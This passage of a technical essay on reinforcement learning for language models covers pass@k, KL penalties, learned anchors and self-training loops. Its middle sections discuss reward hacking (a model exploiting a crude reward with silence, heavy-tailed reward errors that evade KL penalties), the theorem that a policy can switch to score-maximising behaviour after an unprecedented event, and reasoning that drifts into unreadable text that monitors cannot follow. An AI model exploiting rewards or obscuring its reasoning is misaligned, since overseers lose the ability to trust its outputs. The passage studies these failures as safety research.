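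The reinforced models solved more problems when $k$, the number of tries per problem, was 1. As $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforced version when each had 128 tries. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the reinforced model could. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. In one run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

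A model can improve on average and still lose coverage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this as a polarisation of success rates. Suppose a test has just two problems:

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

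The trained model is four times as accurate with one attempt, but it has almost stopped solving the second problem.

The loop tends to cause such losses because it reinforces only what it samples. Suppose a model solves a type of problem by a common method 20% of the time and by a rare one 0.5% of the time. Both get the same reward, but the common method appears 40 times as often, so it gets more reinforcement. In the simplest case, where a policy has one adjustable score per method, the ratio of their probabilities always grows beyond 40 to 1. The model then gets worse at problems that only the rare method solves. The ideal policy for a fixed KL penalty would keep the ratio at 40 to 1.

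More randomness doesn't fully restore the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the reinforced model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, and it still scored below the base model at large $k$. Drawing 32 answers per training problem instead of eight helped only slightly. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

The base model may have solved some problems by lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A base model with more varied answers would benefit more from this than a reinforced one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME, it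 had one for five of six. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same crossover.

Their argument that the base model already contains the reinforced model's reasoning is weaker. They took two AIME problems, had the reinforced model write 16 answers to each, and measured how predictable those answers were under the base model. They were about as predictable as the likelier of the base model's own answers. But this measure, perplexity, averages over tokens. If 499 tokens of an answer are certain and one has a chance of one in a million, the perplexity is 1.03, where 1 means perfectly predictable. An answer can therefore score as predictable even though it contains one step that the base model would hardly ever take.

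Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and it beat its base model at every $k$. DeepSeek-R1's outputs could include solutions that the base model would never have sampled.

### Longer and guided training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually make a model more capable than its base model. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reports that it can. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. They penalised it for moving far from a reference policy, and periodically replaced that reference with a recent version of the model. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains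 were largest where the starting model was weakest, so a study limited to familiar maths problems could miss them.

The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so this is poor evidence about what reinforcement adds to imitation of people. Wu and colleagues, who tested a model from this project in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that when each model gets many attempts, models usually lose more solvable problems than they gain from such training. Both findings can be true, since a model can learn to solve whole types of puzzle and lose the ability to solve scattered problems elsewhere.

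Cai and colleagues tried to extend reinforcement learning to problems that the model rarely or never solved, which they identified by sampling 256 answers to each training problem. A stronger teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the student learned to imitate them. They then trained the student with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole procedure three times. Averaged over five models and three sets of maths problems, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points above the base model, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

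Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The method turned 226 of these into successes, but the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so 38 cases that a base model had solved must have become unsolved.

Because the method uses a teacher's solutions, it is hard to credit the gain to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the base model and with plain GRPO, but not with a model that only imitated the teacher. The test also seems to understate what the starting models could do. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, though DeepSeek had reported 86% for it. The test probably cut its long answers short, in which case some of the "new" ability may be the ability to finish within the length limit. Cai and colleagues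 also report two scores for one trained model on the same problems, 46% and 64%. Their explanation of why a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail is still sound, whatever the size of the gain.

### New abilities from old steps

A model can gain an ability by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem takes five steps, and a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves it $0.3^5 = 0.24\%$ of the time. If the model's accuracy on each step rises to 70%, it solves the problem $0.7^5 = 17\%$ of the time. Making each step 2.3 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole solution 69 times as likely.

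They tested this with four invented systems of algebra, so the models can't have remembered the answers from pretraining. In one, a model adds groups of letters by their place in the alphabet, counting from A as zero, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The models were trained only on single operations, then tested on problems that chained two to five of them. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 tries, the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve 22.6% with reasonable reliability, and it solved these 60% of the time on average.

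Models from the Llama and Gemma families lost accuracy on some single-step operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models lost little. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a model can get worse at a few problems if it gains more on many others.

Wang and colleagues count their result as a new ability because they define an ability by whether repeated sampling finds a solution. By their arithmetic, a base model with a 0.24% chance of success on each try would probably fail 128 times in a row but almost certainly succeed within 2,000 tries. If they allowed 2,000 tries, the same result would count as sharpening. The two descriptions don't conflict, because the new ability arises from sharpening each step.

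Learning to combine different skills seems harder than becoming reliable at a chain of similar steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual rules for transforming strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two rules in a row. The model then solved problems that chained more than two rules. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. They conclude that a developer should first build a base model with the basic skills, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them.

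*Select and Improve* (2026) finds that the second stage can fail. Its problems chain several calculations in a number system where results wrap around, as on a clock. A model that had seen worked examples with two parts improved greatly after reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. A model that knew the individual calculations but had seen no combined examples did not improve. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of rules, which a model might sometimes chain correctly by chance. Starting with three to five parts may produce only groups of failures.

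*OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths tests, gives the least encouraging results. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that needed both. Scores stayed near zero on problems that required a different strategy from the trained one. Wang and colleagues' models only had to repeat one kind of operation and carry the result forward, which a chatbot can already do, whereas the *OMEGA* problems require a model to work out how to combine two methods. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this reading. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

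### What pass@k can settle

If a base model solves as many problems as its reinforced version when each gets 256 attempts per problem ($k = 256$), then the reinforced version's extra successes at $k = 1$ don't require new abilities. If the base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem that the reinforced version solves, it is less safe to infer a new ability, because the base model could still have a success rate of about 1%.

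Pass@k also assumes a perfect verifier, but someone who needs a proof of an unsolved conjecture has no answer key. Reading a thousand wrong proofs to find a right one could take longer than writing it. A reinforced model that gives the right proof first is therefore useful, even if the imitation-trained model could in some sense already produce that proof. Sharpening alone is also enough to exceed the demonstrators, as the imitation-trained chess model does when it always plays its most likely move.

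The most informative experiments therefore use invented tasks, which the model cannot have memorized, cover a wide range of $k$, and separately test imitation on the same data. Yuan and colleagues' comparison with imitation comes closest to isolating what reinforcement learning adds. But their tasks are artificial, and it is unclear how much of ordinary mathematics consists of chaining known operations.

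My reading would be that the evidence fits

 both descriptions: short training on familiar problems mostly sharpens, and long or staged training can make whole solutions common that were once too rare for anyone to see.

### Past human performance in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest place to look for results beyond people, because a verifier can often give a reliable reward. Google DeepMind tested two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It had learned by reinforcement to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. But it took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four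 and a half hours.

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI chose its own graders, three former medallists, which is a weaker check. A few contestants solved all six problems, so neither model beat the best students, though newer models have gone further.

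It is hard to say how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. Google said that its 2025 model used new reinforcement learning techniques, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and had access to a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. Google didn't publish how much each of these contributed, and companies rarely disclose the full training of their strongest models. Outsiders can't attribute a result to a single method without comparing versions of the model that each leave one method out.

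### What still depends on the starting policy

Reinforcement learning removes the performance ceiling because the reward no longer depends on how well people did. It also has no built-in limit on how much more likely an output can become. Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, whereas each round of reinforcement learning can multiply the changes made by the last.

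The starting policy still affects what the loop can find. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, but they covered roughly 200,000 questions, and each question came up only once or twice, with 16 answers each time. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a question, 16 answers would include a solution only 1.6% of the time. Most of what it learned about hard questions must therefore have carried over from easier ones. As its general habits improved, it began to occasionally solve questions of a kind it had previously only failed, and the next rounds could reinforce those successes.

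A model's writing can move away from human writing in the same gradual way. DeepSeek included a small KL penalty, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured how far the model had moved from the policy that imitated people.

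## What a penalty for leaving the human distribution does and does not prevent

If DeepSeek had kept its first reference policy throughout, the KL penalty would still have measured distance from a policy that imitated people. Developers usually do this when the reward comes from human ratings, and they rely on it to keep a model's behaviour acceptable while its score rises.

### How training applies the penalty

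In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The policy then trains on the predicted reward minus a KL penalty. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while each token carries its own part of the penalty, estimated as

$$\beta\left(\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

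Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $b$ is the reference policy, often a model that has already learned from demonstrations. If the new policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference gives it 5%, writing that token adds $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$, to the penalty. Writing a token that is half as likely under the new policy as under the reference subtracts about $0.69\beta$. The total penalty for an answer, averaged over the new policy's own answers, equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

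A developer can keep $\beta$ fixed or adjust it during training to hold the KL near a target. When Cohen and colleagues used a fixed $\beta$, the reward outweighed the penalty once their policy found a high-scoring strategy, and a $\beta$ large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They built a network whose total KL over a whole conversation can't exceed a set limit.

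Kwa and colleagues say the main purpose of the penalty is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Those errors should be smallest on answers like the ones the reward model learned from, so the penalty keeps the policy near such answers. The penalty also protects the quality of the writing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference policy as a source of fluency and reasonable responses. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for research on catalysts, uses the penalty to prevent garbled language, drifting formats and answers that exploit the reward.

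But the penalty does not depend on which answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that it limits how much a policy changes, not in which direction. The chance of cheating stays small only if the reference rarely cheats and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is small.

### Anchoring to a learned imitator

The reference policy is a model of people, so a policy can be close to the model but far from the people. Suppose drivers never cut across a playground, but a model of them gives it a 1% chance. The KL divergence from the drivers to the model, which imitation training tries to reduce, is only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the model is 0 nats from the model but infinitely far from the drivers, because it sometimes does something they never do. This couldn't happen with an ordinary distance, because the triangle inequality ensures that two points close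 to a third are close to each other. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not obey this inequality.

More data might shrink that 1%, but Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideally careful imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which covers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. A hypothesis whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the demonstrators' recorded behaviour. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

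Take the hypothesis that drivers always deliver with care, and a rival that agrees with it until the first time the river floods, after which the drivers do whatever maximises a certain score. If the river has never flooded, both hypotheses have predicted the record equally well, and any amount of dry-weather data leaves them level. The rival's program is longer, because it has to describe the flood and the score. If this takes 20 extra bits, the rival has $2^{-20}$ of the first hypothesis's weight, about a millionth. When the flood comes, a policy can adopt the rival's behaviour for at most $20 \ln 2 = 13.9$ nats. This is the total for the rest of the policy's life, because every action after the switch is further evidence for the rival, and the imitator soon expects more of the same. (Realistic descriptions would take more than 20 bits.)

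Theorem 1 generalizes this. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected score while keeping its total KL from the imitator below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of the programs needed to describe the score, the event, and a number that combines the target score with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. It doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behaved or how long the policy keeps acting.

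Collecting more demonstrations raises the limit only by using up the simple events, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it, and nobody can run Solomonoff induction. So the researchers looked for a similar effect in a real model.

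### The silent teacher

In the teacher experiment described earlier, the student and the reference policy were both Mixtral, an openly available base model. A separate program rated the cheerfulness of each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, scoring empty replies as a neutral 0.5. Rewards were added up over the conversation, so the student could score higher by taking many short turns. For example, twenty empty replies would earn 10 points, twice the maximum for five cheerful ones.

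With a limit of 20 nats, the silent policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but it used nearly all 10 nats moving in that direction. GPT-3.5 compared the teacher's behaviour in pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time. It chose the 10-nat policy over the 20-nat policy 82.3% of the time.

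Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations without raising the KL budget, which lowered the average KL per token. The share of the teacher's empty replies still stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

The result also suggests that the base model assigns silence a higher probability than it has in real conversations. A policy within 10 nats of the base model can do something every time if the base model does it in about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was further from human writers than from the base model, though nobody measured this.

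The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, and the policy switched to it with little penalty, as the proof suggests it would. But no unprecedented event triggered the switch. Silence also scored well because the reward was crude, so the experiment doesn't show that high-scoring behaviour is simple in general. The judge was also a weak model by current standards.

Learned anchors can have the opposite fault too. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied networks that imitate experts at robot tasks by predicting a bell curve of likely actions. Away from the demonstrations, where the network should have been unsure, its curve became narrower. The KL penalty contains the term

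$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the centres of the new policy's curve and the reference's, and $\sigma_0$ is the reference's width. A difference of 0.1 between the centres costs 0.5 nats if the width is 0.1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. The penalty then ties the robot to a confident bad guess. Rudner and colleagues got much better results from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data.

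### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring to a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrators that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. At a flooded road, for example:

| | Turn back | Wait | Drive through |
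|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The probabilities in the last row add up to 70%, and the other 30% of the time the imitator asks a person what to do. An ordinary average of three equally weighted hypotheses would have assigned a 10% probability to driving through, which reinforcement learning could then amplify.

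If the hypotheses the pessimistic imitator keeps include the true description of the demonstrators, it never gives an action more probability than they do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrators, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. A policy within that limit never takes an action that the demonstrators never take. The imitator keeps the true description with high probability if it discards hypotheses cautiously enough.

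Nobody knows how to build this for a large model. One could train several networks and take the lowest probability among them, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. People also have to be available to answer requests for help. The theory guarantees that these requests become rare, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over time, but this can be slow. A probability that falls as $1/t^{0.4}$ meets the condition and is still 0.4% after a million steps. The policy also loses some performance because it can't use good strategies that the demonstrators would never try. The researchers expect it could still be "decently-superhuman".

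### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Even an anchor that matched people perfectly wouldn't make the penalty reliable if the reward could be wrong by a huge amount. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is an answer's true worth and $X$ is the error. A heavy-tailed reward can have a very high average at almost no KL, as an earlier section explained. If the heavy tail comes from the error, the average may rise without any improvement in true worth. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

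For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ points is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1, and that the error has nothing to do with the answer's worth. A policy makes errors above $t$ more common, so that they occur with probability $10/t$, and leaves everything else in proportion:

| Errors made more common | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | Rise in true worth | KL (nats) |
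|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 15 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Above 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0 | 0.0003 |

A developer who watched only the average reward and the KL would see a large gain and almost no movement.

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth. If worth and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at 1 nat raises the proxy by 2 points, and the best policy at 4 nats raises it by 4. In both cases, half the gain is in true worth. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent, and true worth has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true worth without limit.

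Keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, instead of using a KL penalty, leads to a similar problem. If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A sample of 16,000 gives little evidence about one-in-a-million answers, but the automated search mentioned earlier, which looked for extreme scores directly, found none large enough to matter.

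Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose the true worth of answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary answers, those within 1 point of the average, and scores all others exactly. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of worth. Even so, someone who keeps only answers scoring above 8 will keep almost nothing but overrated ordinary ones, because answers truly worth that much are far rarer. However high the threshold, the average worth of the answers kept doesn't exceed about 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0. I get 1, the top of the ordinary range, but their point stands.)

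Such dependence could explain why optimizing a proxy too hard lowers true quality in experiments, even though the reward models tested look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Bounding the reward or the situations reached

A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, so it rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Verifiers that award 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one give bounded rewards. But a bound can also make the reward inaccurate. Suppose a trading system gains \$1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and loses \$1 million on the other, an average loss of about \$9,000 a day. If the developer caps each day's reward at \$1,000 in either direction, the system appears to gain an average of \$980 a day. The bound also has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function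 to the average reward instead leads near-optimal policies to reduce their KL to almost nothing while still exploiting the tail.

Bounding the reward does nothing about cheap, moderate exploits. The silent teacher's reward for each reply was already between 0 and 1.

Another proposal is to penalise unusual situations instead of unusual actions. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), who showed that penalising unusual actions can be ineffective. The proposed penalty compares the system's occupancy measure, which is how often it reaches each situation, with that of people. For example, if a car always steers very slightly further right than people do, each adjustment is almost ordinary, but the car ends up on the pavement. This penalty would then be large, because people are hardly ever on the pavement.

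A penalty on occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation, is harder to compute than one on action probabilities. A program can read a policy's action probabilities directly, but it has to estimate the occupancy measures. For a language model, switching to occupancy measures achieves little, because the situation is the whole text so far and the usual penalty already adds up the log ratios of all its tokens. The heavy-tail result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures.

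### Training without the penalty

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, removes it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. DAPO's reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *BFS-PO* (2026) includes experiments with the same recipe. Other recipes, such as CatalyticMLLM's, keep the penalty.

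*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on models that reason about images and text. The model trained without it learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks for most of the training, but the model trained with it consistently did better on general benchmarks.

Updating the reference model doesn't guarantee stability either. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a maths model until just before its performance began to fall, then made that version the new reference. Even with $\beta$ raised to 0.1, training became unstable after a brief improvement, and keeping the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly. One reason is that the penalty can stay small even when a policy drops most of the reference's behaviour. If a shortcut makes up 1% of the reference's answers, a policy that uses only that shortcut is just $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the reference.

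A model trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily move further than it would under other training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that the clipping described earlier also limits the KL of each step, but this limit is loose over many steps. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so a thousand steps of 0.0001 nats in the same direction can add up to about 100 nats.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how far training moves a model from its base model, using a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a larger model trained on a robot task. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty matched the new-task performance of supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, but it moved the model less far from the base model and caused much less forgetting of earlier abilities. In the language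 models, KL from the base model on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

In a smaller experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, it initially outputs "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% and "7" 20%. The closest policy that is always right outputs "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25%, which is 0.22 nats away. If a teacher happens to label the image "2" every time, imitating those labels moves the network 1.6 nats. Reinforcement learning starts from the network's own outputs, so it tends to stay near them. Versions that trained only on the network's own correct outputs also stayed close, which suggests that sampling from the network matters more than penalizing mistakes.

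Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this training converges to the policy closest to the base model among those that always earn the reward. Ordinary updates can end further away because they favour whatever is already common, as the last section explained. Even the closest policy may be far from the base model if the base model rarely succeeds, and it keeps any exploits that earn the reward.

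### How far the language of reasoning drifts

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that a reward that depends only on the final answer sets no limit on how far the reasoning before it can move from human language. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because its loss includes a term for every token of a written solution.

The proof concerns where training could go, so it is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings about where it usually goes. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears mainly when a model has to find new behaviour. They trained three small base models on school maths problems, comparing reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. Other models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the trained models' reasoning, without seeing the question.

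Two of the models, from the Llama and Gemma families, got almost no problems right before training. Their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when the two versions solved about the same number of problems. The third, from the Qwen family, could already solve most of the problems it solved after training, and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Its reasoning was about equally readable after either kind of training. These results are only suggestive, because they come from three small models and one dataset.

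Separate runs of the same Llama or Gemma model also drifted in different directions, and were worse at reading one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned versions were. A developer therefore can't assume that a model from one run can monitor the reasoning of a model from another.

Larger models show more extreme drift. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025), who found unreadable stretches inside otherwise valid reasoning by frontier models. Removing those stretches considerably lowered performance, so the unreadable text seems to have helped the models.

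Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, is more pessimistic than the evidence requires. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. It is a KL divergence with the human distribution first, so it penalises a model for leaving out things people do. If people get 10% of problems wrong, a model that is wrong once in a million times is at least 1.06 nats from them, and one that is wrong once in a trillion times is at least 2.44. Drift therefore grows without limit as errors disappear, even if all the reasoning is in plain English. They acknowledge that the change can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model gave correct answers after the reasoning people use for wrong ones, its words would have changed their meaning. That doesn't rule out a model that reasons correctly in ordinary language.

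Readable reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with rewards for correct answers only. To see whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text short at different points and checked whether its prediction changed. The prediction came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks. They also asked another model to answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it, and the two answers came to agree less often in 17 tasks. Many of the puzzles didn't need written reasoning, since training the model to answer directly worked about as well on them.

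Training briefly on good worked solutions before reinforcement learning improved both measures. Adding rewards based on the two measures also improved them without lowering accuracy, whereas DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered accuracy. The second measure is lenient, however, because reasoning can pass it while leaving out some necessary steps, as Yu and colleagues point out.

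## Training repeatedly on a model's own selected outputs

Drawing $n$ answers and keeping the best can make any given answer at most $n$ times as likely, but this limit applies to only one round of selection. A developer can train the model to produce the selected answers, draw new answers from the trained model, select again, and repeat. Each later round starts from the model trained in the previous round instead of the one trained to imitate people.

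The performance ceiling still holds within each round, because a model that copies the selected outputs perfectly scores no better on average than they do. But those outputs are better than what the model produced before, so the demonstrator improves from round to round.

### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) built such a loop for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their method, expert iteration, combines a slow tree search (the "expert") with a fast neural network (the "apprentice"). The apprentice plays itself to generate positions. The search runs 10,000 playouts from each position, and a new apprentice learns to predict how the search divided them among the moves. The new apprentice then guides the next search.

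The loop needs no human games. The first expert was a tree search without a network, which judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game (playouts). A network trained on 400,000 of this expert's decisions won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the original expert, while the original expert with twice as many playouts won 56%.

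Later apprentices comfortably outperformed early experts. The final search beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75% of games when both used 10,000 playouts, and in 59% when MoHex used ten times as many. Performance was still improving when training stopped. A newer, considerably stronger version of MoHex wasn't available for comparison.

### Learning from correct answers

A language model can run a similar loop by sampling solutions and keeping those that end in the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They showed it a few worked examples, had it reason through thousands of questions, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The fine-tuned model then generated the next round's training data.

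As in reinforcement learning, problems that the model always fails teach it nothing, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint before training, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

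| Test | Worked examples only | Fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 36.6 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

On the common-sense questions, STaR nearly matched a fine-tuned model 30 times larger, which scored 73.0%, but people score 89%. On addition, a single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit numbers from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model correctly answered 89.5% of sums with numbers of up to five digits. Without hints, it generally mastered each number length only after the previous one.

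Checking only final answers lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The common-sense questions have five options, so a random guess is right about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more randomly to find more correct answers, but this also produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and models trained on these samples performed worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR also often damages calibration, so a model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right.

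In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on up to ten correct solutions per problem. They didn't use hints. In early tests, hints had led to many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

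The largest model reached 41% on the maths test after two rounds and 41.9% after three, a total gain of about six percentage points. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%. A likely reason for the difference is that training on some problems helps with others. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. If it draws 96 solutions at once, it has a 62% chance of finding a correct one. Suppose it instead draws 32, then trains on other problems, which raises its success rate on this one to 5%. Drawing another 32 then gives it an 81% chance.

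More rounds can also reduce test accuracy. On programming problems, it fell in the second round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems.

Training on the model's own solutions nevertheless worked better than training on human ones, even when each set had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so maths questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would already write. The model trained on its own solutions also solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues studied.

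The gains from this loop haven't always levelled off so soon. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robot policy trained on the results of its own searches succeeded 13.3% of the time at first, 20.0% after one round and 46.7% after two.

### How small steps compound

To calculate how far such a loop can move a model, let $u$ again be the share of the original policy's outputs that score below a given output. As shown earlier, the best of $n$ samples scores below that output with probability $u^n$. If training reproduces best-of-$n$ exactly, a single sample from the trained model also scores below it with probability $u^n$. In the next round, the best of $n$ samples does so with probability

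$$(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}.$$

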